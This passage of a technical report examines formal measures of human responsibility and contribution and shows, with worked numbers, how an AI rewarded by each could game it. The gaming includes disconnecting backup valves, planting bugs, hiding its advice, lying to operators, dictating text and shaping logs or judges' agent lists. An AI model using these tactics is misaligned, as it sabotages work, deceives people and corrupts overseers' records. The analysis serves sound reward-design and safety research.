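Under a responsibility reward, the same flaw gives the AI a reason to stop people from trying again. Suppose an operator closes a valve at the first attempt 90% of the time and always succeeds at the second if the first fails. A success at the first attempt scores only 1/2, because the operator would have tried again after a failure, while a success at the second scores 1. The expected score is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$, so $J = 1 + 0.55\lambda$. If the AI locks the controls after one attempt, $J = 0.9 + 0.9\lambda$, which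 is higher once $\lambda$ passes about 0.29.

The repair that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, besides leaving a person's own actions in the contingency out of $n$, averages over all the ways in which the outcome could have been different, instead of taking the most favourable one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_c b_c \, (m_c / n_c)}{\sum_c b_c}.$$

Each $c$ consists of a cause, its contingency, and the alternative actions that would have changed the result, and $b_c$ is the weight of $c$. The operator now scores 1 for a success at either attempt, so the AI gains nothing by locking the controls.

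The repair does less about inflation, because it removes actions from the contingency and the nine presses can all belong to the cause. If each press depends only on the current screen in the model, the human still scores 9/10. If each press also depends on the human's memory of earlier presses, the last eight move into the contingency, the repair drops them, and the score returns to 1/2. But the AI could send the nine buttons to nine employees who don't know about one another. Each then scores 1/10, and their total is 9/10 with or without the repair.

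Averaging also lets the AI raise the human's score by asking for more confirmations. Suppose the report needs both the AI's work, logged as one step, and the human's confirmation. Each of them has one way to stop the report, so with equal weights the human scores 1/2. If the AI demands nine confirmations, the human has nine of the ten ways to stop the report and scores 9/10.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their measures on a team version of Goofspiel. In each round, the players bid cards for a prize card, and the team with the higher total takes it. The researchers controlled one team of two. In 50 games for each deck size from four to eight cards, they looked for the plays that had kept that team from winning.

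One five-card game ended in a 0–0 draw, and their list contains 19 ways the team could have won. The first player could have won it by changing only the opening card, so scores 1 under $m/n$. The second player would have needed another card to change too, and scores 1/2. But more of the 19 ways involve the second player. The repaired measure with equal weights reverses the order, giving the first player about 0.32 and the second about 0.61.

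The team took 12 actions in the six-card games, and in at least half of these games the 2015 definition placed two or more actions in a cause when they belonged in the contingency. The $m/n$ score was the most sensitive to correcting this error. Removing causes with superfluous actions changed the score in only one of the 250 games. The players followed simple fixed rules and the researchers knew every shuffle, so the experiment shows how much the choice of definition can matter under ideal conditions, but not how often it would matter in an office.

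### Who writes the model

A modeller can change a score without changing anything in the world. In the leak example, the operator scores 1/3 when both automatic valves also close. Suppose the two valves share a power supply, and the modeller adds a variable for it. Switching off the power then disables both valves with one change instead of two, which raises the operator's score to 1/2.

Omissions give an AI even more ways to game the measure. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, in which the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so if the model has variables for them, their inaction is also a cause of his illness. Halpern can exclude their inaction as a cause by leaving them out of the model or by ranking it as normal for doctors not to treat patients who aren't theirs. An AI could display a "stop" button for an hour while it works.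 If the model has a variable for the button, the human scores 1 for not pressing it.

Even with an agreed model, the exact score is hard to calculate. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) showed that checking a cause is harder under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition than under their original one. Even if every variable has only two values, the problem belongs to a class that most theorists believe is harder than NP, because a contingency must still pass the test if we undo any part of it.

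The original definition, the easier of the two, is also easier to game. In an example that Aleksandrowicz and colleagues repeat, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun but B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. That takes two changes, so A scores 1/3. An AI could get a human the same 1/3 by asking the human for a draft, ignoring it and sending its own. Under the 2005 definition, A and the human both score 0.

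For team plans, Alechina and colleagues found that the calculation is fast when there is only one way to prepare for each step, and that alternative routes make it hard. A designer who needs quick scores therefore has a reason to prefer plans without alternatives, but those plans fail if any one person fails to do their part.

### Shortcuts, logs and judges

In practice, a designer would have to approximate. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) describes a method that starts from a record of what each agent did, infers the hidden circumstances, and searches a tree of alternative actions for causes within a fixed computing budget. In three card games, the method almost always beat simpler searches. But when the record revealed too little about the circumstances, a good approximation could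 be impossible even with unlimited computation.

As a shortcut in their Goofspiel experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues considered only causes and contingencies that together contained at most four actions. Under that limit, an AI would add buttons until there were three, giving the human a score of 3/4. A fourth button would make the cause too large for the search to find, and the human would score 0. The limit happens to restrain the trick, but the search would also miss a human's real contribution to any outcome with many overlapping causes.

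If an assistant does thousands of different jobs, software would have to build each causal model from logs, and the AI's own activity produces much of what those logs contain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions, depending on how an organisation designs its logging. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request but not who started the task.

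The log's level of detail matters as much as gaps do. Take the report that needs nine human confirmations. If the log covers all of the AI's work in one line, such as "report completed", the human scores 9/10 under the averaged measure. If it lists the AI's 40 steps, the human scores 9/49, or about 0.18. Both logs are true, so an AI that can choose the level of detail can choose between those scores.

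Existing tools for tracing failures in teams of AI agents avoid much of the calculation by adopting a convention about which step to blame. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) blames the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) blames the step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a checker later misses it, the first rule blames the agent that invented it and the second blames the checker. Applied to successes, the second rule would credit the step that made success certain, which for the report is the human's keypress.

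A designer could also ask a language model to judge who contributed. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that such judges had low accuracy on two benchmarks and often confused symptoms with causes. Newer models may well do better, but they still depend on the information they receive. The instructions in *VerifyMAS* (2026) tell the judge to name only agents on a supplied list. This guards against invented names, but if an AI supplies the list, it can leave off the sub-agents that did most of the work.

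## Whether other measures of human contribution can be gamed

A designer who finds that an AI can easily raise a person's degree of responsibility might try another formula. There are plenty to choose from, but they don't measure the same thing. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how researchers should disclose AI's part in mathematical work, argues that a percentage split between human and machine "lacks a stable interpretation unless the quantity being measured is specified". Leaving aside targets based on people's power over future events, the main candidates measure uncertainty, text, shares of a joint result, or beliefs and effort. Each closes off some of the AI's options and opens others. (As before, uncredited calculations come from no published work.)

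### The uncertainty left to the human

If a person approves whatever the AI proposes, anyone who knows the proposal can predict the result. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer built a measure on this idea in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Let $Y$ be the automation's output, such as a recommendation, and $Z$ the action that finally follows. The human's share of responsibility is

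$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

Here $H$ stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, not for the human's act. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an event that is 99% certain has 0.08. The numerator is the uncertainty about the result that remains once one knows the automation's output. The human scores 0 if the output determines the result and 1 if the result is independent of the output.

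Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or as something that resembles a target. A human operator sees the classification, has some independent information and decides whether to fire. Their main calculation assumes that one object in five is a target and that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the automation is. The results depend mostly on *sensitivity*, which is how well the human or the machine can tell targets from other objects. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the human's, the human's share drops below 20%. The share is close to 0% when the machine's sensitivity is more than three times the human's, and close to 100% when it is less than a third of the human's. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because an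 unreliable classification helps little even when the operator is also poor at identifying targets.

The operator can overrule the machine in all these cases, so the decision to fire always has a degree of responsibility of 1. The entropy measure shows much better how little the operator may be adding. Douer and Meyer also find that the operator's share can be the same whether the operator must authorise each shot or can only stop it, and conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

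An AI that can choose what the human sees can raise the human's score by hiding useful information. Suppose it recommends yes half the time and no half the time, and the person follows the recommendation 99% of the time. Knowing the recommendation leaves only about 0.08 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the person's decision, so the person scores about 0.08. Now suppose the AI hides its recommendation, and the person, who knows nothing about the matter, tosses a coin. The decision is then independent of the recommendation, so the person scores 1. If the recommendation is right 95% of the time and a right decision is worth 1, hiding it lowers the chance of a right decision from 94.1% to 50%, but still raises $J$ when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.48.

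A low score doesn't prove that the person copied the AI, either. If a person and an AI judge the same cases independently and each is right 99% of the time, they agree in 98% of cases, and the person scores only about 0.14.

Douer and Meyer prove that, in the weapon example, the human's share falls as the automation gets more sensitive, so an AI rewarded for that share has a reason to give worse advice. It could also adopt priorities that differ from the human's. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator and both weigh mistakes alike, the operator's share is under 10%. If their thresholds for firing differ by a factor of more than ten, the share rises to 40–50%, because the operator sensibly stops relying on the machine. Persuading the operator that good advice is unreliable would have much the same effect.

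The ratio can be high even when the result is almost certain. Suppose the AI recommends sending every report and the human sends 99% of them. A recommendation that never varies carries no information, so the numerator and the denominator are both 0.08 bits, and the score is 1. Describing the result in more detail helps. If $Z$ records which of 1,024 equally likely reports the client receives, it has about 10 bits of entropy. The AI's output determines nearly all of this entropy, so the human's score drops below 0.01.

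Backups also remain a problem. In the leak example, with an operator and two parallel valves, the operator's entropy score is 0.35. Disconnecting both valves raises it to 1, and the AI gains from doing so once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.15. If the valves are on standby, the score is 0.35 when the log $Y$ records whether each valve was ready, but 0.99 when it records only whether each one closed. Anything the AI does that $Y$ doesn't record counts as the human's contribution.

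The measure averages over many decisions and assumes that neither the person nor the system changes, so it is a poor fit for coaching, which is supposed to change the person. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares the measure's predictions with what people did and how responsible they felt. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other scores for single events.

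One score estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. In one example, a machine reports a signal, but the person's observation strongly suggests there is none. A signal is 72% likely given only the machine's report, 1% likely given only the person's observation, and 8% likely given both. Since the combined estimate is much closer to the person's, the person gets 79% of the responsibility for the information. The other score measures how reasonable the choice was, given everything the person knew. Ignoring the machine was fully reasonable and scores 1, although there really was a signal.

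These scores could help an investigator after an accident, but they don't stop an AI from withholding information, because someone who knows nothing and faces two options with equal stakes is perfectly reasonable whichever they pick.

### Text that the person enters

For written work, one can ask how much of the text's information came from the human. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, define the human contribution as

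$$\phi = \frac{I(x;y)}{I(y)}, \qquad I(x;y) = I(y) - I(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is what the person typed and $y$ is the finished text. $I(y)$ is how surprising the text is to a language model that hasn't seen the person's input (the negative logarithm of the text's probability), and $I(y \mid x)$ is how surprising it is to a model that has. If the input makes the text much less surprising, the person supplied much of its information.

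Xie and colleagues tested this on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. Language models either polished a complete human text or wrote a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a few words naming the subject. The scores generally decreased in that order. Three annotators then compared 1,500 pairs of outputs, and their majority verdict matched the measure's ranking 95.93% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the comparison used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and the annotators' instructions included the measure's own definition of human contribution.

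Pressing the "send" button adds no information to the text, so it scores almost nothing under this measure. The measure also gives an AI a reason to avoid padding, since longer articles written from the same title scored lower. Xie and colleagues tried two attacks, adding either "Always choose words you rarely use" or "Mimic human writing" to the prompts, and neither had much effect. But both attacks changed only the style of the output and left the person's information unchanged, whereas an assistant can influence what the person types.

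The easiest way to game this measure is for the AI to dictate what the user enters. Suppose an AI drafts a letter in one window and asks the user to paste it into another for a final polish. If the polished letter contains 1,500 bits of information, and only 30 remain once the model has seen the pasted draft, the user's contribution is 0.98, even if the user has not read it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that any text could come from a prompt that asks a model to repeat it, which would make the human contribution nearly 100%.

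This point motivates a second version of the measure, which needs only the finished text and estimates the minimum a human must have contributed. It distinguishes human from AI writing very well on four standard test sets, so it would probably give dictated text a low score. But it depends only on how surprising the words are. If $s$ is the average surprise per token (a word or part of a word), the estimate with the model Llama-3 is $1 - 0.55/s$. An AI could therefore raise the human's score from 0.5 to 0.75 by choosing odder words that raise $s$ from 1.1 to 2.2. The two attacks tested only the first version of the measure.

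An AI can raise the score on both versions by having the user supply random text. Suppose a text has 600 bits of information, of which the user supplied 60, for a score of 0.1. The AI asks the user to make up a random 40-character reference code and prints it at the bottom. The code adds about 240 bits, all from the user, and the score rises to 0.36.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) presents CoTrace, a tool that uses the log of a collaboration to measure what the human and the AI each contributed to its goals and requirements, rather than to its words. Pasting a letter should count for less under this approach if the log shows that the AI decided what the letter had to contain. However, CoTrace measures only contributions to explicitly stated goals, so an AI could ask leading questions until the user states the requirements the AI had already chosen.

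The entropy and text measures fail in opposite ways, which *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) helps to explain. The paper divides the information that a human and an AI provide about a result into four parts: what only the human provides, what only the AI provides, what both provide, and what only the two together provide (synergy). If the human and the AI together fully determine the result, the entropy measure counts the human-only part and the synergy. The text measure, averaged over many texts, counts the human-only part and the part that both provide. The user and the AI both provide the content of a dictated letter, so it scores close to 1 on the text measure and 0 on the entropy measure. A random code or a coin toss is human-only information, so both measures count it.

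An AI could also game a reward for synergy alone. Suppose it picks yes or no at random, and reverses its pick if the person's coin lands heads. Neither the pick nor the coin gives any information about the result by itself, but together they determine it, so the synergy is as large as it can be. Rewarding only the human-only part would give the AI no credit for drawing out a person's knowledge with a good question, because *Claims of emergence* treats knowledge that emerges only this way as synergy.

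### Shares of a fixed total

The Shapley value, which Mu and Najib used for their two cars, avoids a basic oddity of Chockler and Halpern's measure, that the human and the AI can both score 1. Imagine the participants joining a project one by one in random order. Each gets credit for what their arrival adds, averaged over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is what group $S$ can achieve and there are $n$ participants, participant $i$ gets

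$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The shares add up to the value of the whole project, so the human's share can rise only if the AI's share falls or the total grows.

If the report goes out only when every step happens, only the last participant to join adds anything. Each is equally likely to be last, so each of the $n$ participants gets $1/n$ of the credit. If the human who presses "send" and the AI are the only two participants, the human gets 1/2. If each of the AI's 40 steps counts as a separate participant, the human gets 1/41. If the AI's work counts as one step and the human has to confirm nine times, with each confirmation counted separately, the human gets 9/10 in total.

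Mu and Najib's version gives shares to agents, so an AI gains nothing by adding confirmations. But the human gets 1/2 whether they did 39 of the 40 steps or only pressed the key, since the report needs both the human and the AI. An AI that works through sub-agents can also change the number of participants. It could present 40 sub-agents as one, or ask nine employees to sign, which would give people 9/10 of the credit.

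The Shapley value does stop an AI from gaining by putting backups on standby. It depends on whether a group could stop the leak, and the two automatic valves could do that equally well whether they acted at once or waited for the operator to fail. The operator's share is about 0.316 either way. This happens to equal the expected degree of responsibility when all three valves act in parallel, so the AI still gains by disconnecting the automatic valves once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.17, the same threshold as before.

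Planting a bug also still works. If the AI can finish the program alone, it gets all the credit. If it plants a bug that only the programmer will fix, neither can succeed alone, and they share the credit equally. With a 90% chance of a fix, the programmer's expected share rises from 0 to 0.45, so the AI gains from planting the bug once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.2. The earlier threshold was 1.1, so the Shapley value makes this sabotage less attractive but doesn't remove the incentive.

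Mathematicians like the Shapley value because it is the only method that satisfies certain fairness conditions. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proves a version of this result for agents that act over many steps. It also shows that the Shapley value violates performance monotonicity, so an agent can get more blame for performing better, which is a serious weakness in a measure meant to guide behaviour.

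*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents in systems of many AI agents, uses the Shapley value more modestly. It reports causes, shares of responsibility, and accountability separately, and weights accountability by what people could have foreseen and controlled. It also reports how much of the result came from the agents' interaction rather than from what each could have done alone. When every step is necessary, the interaction accounts for the whole result, whether the human wrote the analysis or pressed a key. HANSARD gives investigators the evidence and the measure but no verdict, on the grounds that no formal measure of responsibility reliably tracks human judgment. An AI in training receives only the number, with no investigator to add that judgment.

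### Scores that follow beliefs

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame averages responsibility over the situations a person considered possible before acting:

$$\mathrm{db} = \sum_{(M,u)} \Pr(M,u)\;\mathrm{dr}\big((M_{X \leftarrow x},u),\ X = x,\ \varphi\big).$$

They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. All ten shoot, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But nobody knows who has the live bullets. If each marksman thinks there is a one in ten chance that he has them, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

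Degree of blame depends on the marksman's own probabilities, which may be wrong. A marksman who is certain he has blanks has degree of blame 0 even if he fires the fatal shot, and one who is wrongly certain he has the live bullets has degree of blame 1. If an officer privately convinced each of the ten marksmen that his own rifle held the live bullets, their total blame would rise from 1 to 10, although the shooting itself would not change.

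An AI that earned reward for a high degree of blame (or credit, for a good result) could do the same. In the 11–0 vote, it could leave the votes alone and tell the human that the others had split five to five. The human's degree of responsibility would still be 1/6, but the score based on belief would be 1. The AI could also tell the operator that the automatic valves were broken when they were working. Lying about the valves is safer than disconnecting them and doesn't reduce $V$, so the AI gains from it for any positive $\lambda$. But the same score also gives the AI a reason to correct people who underestimate their influence, which is useful when the correction is true.

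A designer could use the beliefs the person should have had, as courts often do, but this doesn't help much when the AI is the person's main source of information, because it may be reasonable for the person to believe the AI. The designer could instead use the true probabilities, but then the score becomes the expected degree of responsibility, which the AI can game in all the ways described earlier.

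### Blame, praise and effort

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with how much an act changed the chance of the outcome. For an act $a$ and an alternative $a'$, let

$$\delta_{a,a'} = \max\big(0,\ \Pr(\varphi \mid a) - \Pr(\varphi \mid a')\big),$$

where $\Pr(\varphi \mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome if the person does $a$. They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost more:

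$$\mathrm{blame}(a) = \max_{a'}\ \delta_{a,a'} \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of an act, including effort, time and danger. A smaller $N$ makes costs matter more. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction made Tom's death certain, but the high cost of saving Tom removes most of the blame.

If applied to good outcomes, this formula would credit Bob with Tom's survival merely because Bob didn't shoot him, much as the degree of responsibility can credit a user for not pressing a "stop" button. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define praise differently. They compare the act with a default, typically doing nothing, so leaving the button alone earns no praise. They also require that the person intended the outcome, meaning roughly that the person acted in order to bring it about. Someone who clicks "approve" only to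 get rid of a window would score 0. This would improve on the other measures, but a designer has to infer intentions from behaviour, and can't tell from the click alone whether the person meant to approve or just to close the window.

A user who wants the report to go out still earns full praise for pressing "send", because doing so raises the probability that it is sent from 0 to 1. The measure also depends on backups. If the operator's valve is certain to work and the two automatic valves would stop 99.75% of leaks without it, closing it raises the chance of success by only 0.0025. The AI could raise that figure to 1 by disconnecting the automatic valves or, if the designer calculates the probabilities from the operator's beliefs, by falsely telling the operator that they are broken.

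When an act doesn't determine the outcome by itself, praise also rises with effort, so the AI has a reason to make the person's work harder. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly prevent this by counting no more effort than the easiest equally effective act would have required. Filling in a long form earns no extra praise if a short one would have worked as well, but the AI can still raise the score by taking the short form away.

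The same approach gives strange results for groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each has almost no individual blame when the fish die out. Friedenberg and Halpern instead calculate the blame of the whole group, which depends on how hard it would have been to coordinate, then divide it among the fishermen using the Shapley value.

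The committee example shows how strongly the scores depend on beliefs. Seven people vote on a bill that needs four yes votes, and it fails. One member who voted no thought that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and her blame is 0.073. Another also voted no but put the chance at 40%. Her blame is 0.125, because she had more reason to think that the group needed to act. An AI could produce a change of that size, without changing any votes, by telling members that their colleagues were reluctant. An AI that handled the committee's messages could also make coordination easier or harder.

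In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin instead measure how much more often a human-AI system goes wrong than a human working alone, and discount the difference if the system saves effort. They hold the human responsible for an individual error if the AI had flagged the case for human review and the human alone would have made the same mistake. Otherwise, they hold the AI and the designers of the flagging system responsible.

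In one of their tests, a weaker image classifier looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays and passed uncertain cases to a stronger one, which stood in for a doctor. The combined system's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the stand-in alone. The combined system made 73 errors that the stand-in would have avoided and 85 that it would have made too. The weaker classifier had flagged only two of those 85. In a second test, on essay grading, they report a blameworthiness of 0.522, but this figure compares the grades with perfect agreement, whereas their definition calls for a comparison with what human graders achieve.

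Comparing a system with a human working alone is a good way to find out whether the AI is doing harm, but it would make a perverse reward. If the weaker classifier had flagged all 85 shared errors, the human's tally would have risen from 2 to 85 without changing any diagnosis. Flagging the other 73 errors would have corrected them but added nothing to the tally. An AI rewarded for human responsibility for errors would therefore pass people the cases it expected them to get wrong.

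### Combining the measures

The table shows whether an AI can raise the human's score with each tactic. The framework by Qi, Schölkopf and Jin is missing because it assigns individual errors to the parties instead of scoring a person's contribution.

| Measure | Bare keypress | Removing backups | Putting backups on standby | Splitting or merging steps | Hiding advice or adding noise | Misleading people |
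|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Entropy | Only if the AI's advice never varies | Yes | Depends on the log | No | Yes | Yes |
| Text information | No, but dictated text works | Not applicable | Not applicable | No | Yes | No |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Degree of blame | Yes | If the person knows | If the person knows | Yes | No | Yes |
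| Praise | If the person wants the result | If the person knows | No | No | No | Yes |

Since the measures have different weaknesses, a designer might combine them. The obvious pair is the degree of responsibility, which ignores whether people think for themselves, and the entropy measure, which gives rubber stamps a low score:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{dr}_H \times \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

A reviewer who follows varied advice 99% of the time now scores only 0.08, even though each decision is pivotal. But the product is still high whenever both factors are high, and an uninformed person at an approval gate maximises both.

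Suppose half of all reports are sound. A right decision to release or block a report is worth 10, and a wrong one is worth nothing. The AI's assessment is right 95% of the time. A careful reviewer overrules it in 4% of cases and is right in three quarters of those, so 97% of the reviewer's decisions are right. The reviewer's score is about 0.24, which gives $J = 9.7 + 0.24\lambda$. If the AI provides no assessment and no evidence, the reviewer has to guess. The guess is still pivotal and nothing from the AI predicts it, so the score is 1 and $J = 5 + \lambda$. This is higher than the $J$ from careful review once $\lambda$ exceeds about 6.2.

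If the reviewer knows something about the subject, the AI has a reason to keep quiet at much lower weights. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time without help gives $J = 8 + \lambda$, which beats the careful, well-informed review once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.2. In the machine repair example, where success was also worth 10, the designer needed $\lambda$ above 2.5 to get the AI to coach. Multiplying by Douer and Meyer's score for reasonableness wouldn't change the guesser's result, because a guess between equal options is fully reasonable.

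Counting only the uncertainty that the human resolves correctly helps more. Let $T$ be whether the report is sound. The quantity $I(T; Z \mid Y)$ is the information that the human's decision gives about $T$ beyond what the AI's assessment already gives. A guess then scores 0, and the careful reviewer scores about 0.11 bits. But the reviewer who is right 80% of the time without help scores 0.28, because there is no assessment to subtract. The AI therefore still gains by withholding its assessment, though only once $\lambda$ exceeds about 10. The designer also has to find out which reports were sound before rewarding the AI.

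## What experiments show about judging credit and gaming scores

No published experiment seems to have trained or prompted an AI to raise a human's causal responsibility. Nobody therefore knows how often an AI with a responsibility reward would disconnect a backup or ask for a needless keypress. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of how people and language models judge responsibility, and of how AI agents behave when they have a chance to cheat. (Calculations without a named source are again the report's own.)

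### How people divide credit and blame

Calculating a degree of responsibility is hard, so a designer might instead train the AI on people's ratings of how responsible someone was. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, studied how people make such ratings. Participants played a team game with three computer players, counting triangles in complex diagrams. Three groups of participants each had a different rule for combining the players' answers into a team result. After each round, participants rated every player's responsibility for the result.

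The ratings varied with the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted them best. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what AI researchers can learn from the social sciences, names two of the less accurate models, a simple counterfactual model and one that based responsibility on how far a player's count was from the right answer. Chockler and Halpern's measure also depends on the rule. Four accurate players each score 1 if the team needs all four counts, but 1/4 if one is enough.

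This is good evidence that the measure captures something about ordinary judgment, at least in a simple game with known rules. But replacing the formula with human raters may not remove its loopholes, because if people's ratings follow the formula, an AI that games the formula may raise the ratings too.

Chockler and Halpern count only the shortest route to making an act pivotal, but Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, found in three experiments that people also respond to the number of routes. Some members of their teams were complements, who both had to succeed, and others were substitutes, only one of whom had to. When a team lost, people blamed a member more if a complement had succeeded than if a substitute had. That makes sense, because a complement's success is wasted without the other member's, while a substitute's success makes the other member less necessary.

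An AI might be able to exploit this. Suppose a human and an AI each check a report for an error, either check is enough, and both succeed. The human's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the AI splits its check into ten necessary steps, the human's degree is still 1/2, but there are now ten ways, instead of one, for a single change to make the human pivotal. Raters who are sensitive to the number of ways might then give the human more credit for the same work. This is a guess, because the result that Zultan and colleagues emphasise is about blame for a loss, and people may judge credit differently.

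Raters also consider skill, which the formula leaves out. In *Blame the Skilled*, Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado asked people to judge teams of darts players and found that the ratings depended on the players' skill as well as their performance. Considering skill could help a rater distinguish an expert's decision from a routine keypress. But if the rater relies on the AI's account of the work, the AI can influence how skilled the person seems.

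These findings don't settle whether people give extra credit to whoever acts last. The order of actions doesn't affect the formula's result, but a rater who sees a report go out the moment someone presses "send" might give that person more credit. A designer would need to test this before relying on ratings.

### Measured and felt responsibility

People could also rate their own contribution. In two experiments, Douer and Meyer compared the share of responsibility their entropy measure predicts for a perfectly rational person, the share people actually took, and how responsible they felt.

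In the first experiment, 60 students acted as quality inspectors in a factory. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a classification system's output. Defective and intact items were fairly easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the other half. Each student did 100 trials with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one.

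In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One system's threshold matched the students' own payoffs. The other was set to miss almost no defects, but it also flagged 65% of the intact items.

| Task and system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, less accurate system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
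| Easy task, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard task, less accurate system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Hard task, accurate system (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard task, accurate system with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the correlation was 0.98 between predicted and measured shares and 0.94 between measured and felt responsibility. Both use only the six condition averages, and a correlation can be high even when the paired values are far apart. With the hard task and an accurate system, students took a share of 43% to 46% when 12% would have been best. They overestimated their own ability, and in the first experiment they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. The entropy measure counts this mistake as human contribution, so an AI rewarded for a high score would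 have no reason to correct it.

The table also shows that weakening the system raises the measured share more than improving the person does. In the first experiment, replacing the accurate system with the less accurate one added 25 to 31 percentage points, while an equally large improvement in the person's ability to tell the items apart added only 8 to 14.

The second experiment comes closest to testing a way of gaming the measure. The false-alarm system, whose priorities differed from the students', was less useful to them, so their measured share roughly doubled, from 43% to 85%, as Douer and Meyer's theory predicts. Their sensitivity (their ability to tell defective items from intact ones with the system's help) fell from 2.0 to 1.0, about what they would have managed alone. At a neutral threshold, that drop means catching about 69% of defects instead of 84%, and wrongly flagging 31%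 of intact items instead of 16%.

Rewarding an AI for how responsible people feel would be no safer. In both experiments, that feeling depended more on how capable the system seemed than on how much the person had contributed. Students in the second experiment rated the false-alarm system's ability at 3.6 out of 7 and the other system's at 5.9, although the two were equally sensitive. An AI could therefore make people feel more responsible by appearing less competent. Students' ratings of how responsible another person would be in the same situation followed a similar pattern, so asking an onlooker may not help.

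### Language models as judges

An AI in training produces far more results than people could rate, so another language model would probably do much of the judging. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about how responsible or blameworthy someone in a short story was. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader chooses the one with workers inside, and the strike injures them. The platoon leader and the soldier who carries out the order both know about the workers, but the general doesn't.

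On a simple causal model, each of the three is a but-for cause of the injuries and has a degree of responsibility of 1. A judge can also consider what each knew. Yu and colleagues found that the models' judgments partly agreed with human experts' judgments, and that larger models agreed more. The researchers kept only questions on which two experts had given the same answer, so agreement on harder cases is probably lower. They also altered the models' internal representations of factors such as intention and foreknowledge, and the judgments shifted in the directions that psychological theory predicts.

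A language model might therefore detect something the formula leaves out, such as that a person pressed "send" without reading the report. But it would have to rely on a record that the AI in training had helped to write. Yu and colleagues' stories are about harm, so they provide little evidence on how models assign credit for success. They also don't test what happens when one of the parties writes the story to influence the judge.

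### Agents that avoid their own responsibility

Researchers have designed agents that take into account their own responsibility, rather than a human's. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, trained one in a simulated forest. The agent gets a reward of 10 for camping at a safe spot, or 20 for camping at a more convenient spot where its campfire will burn down the forest. The reward falls by 100 if the forest burns, but an arsonist will burn it down even if the agent camps at the safe spot. An agent that only maximises reward therefore camps at the dangerous spot, for a total of −80 instead of −90.

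Herlau instead penalized the agent for the fire only if the agent was to blame for an actual cause of it. Safe camping is then worth 10, while dangerous camping is still worth −80 if the agent bears full blame. The trained agent avoided causing the fire. The result depends on the definition of causation, because under Halpern's 2015 definition the campfire is only part of a cause.

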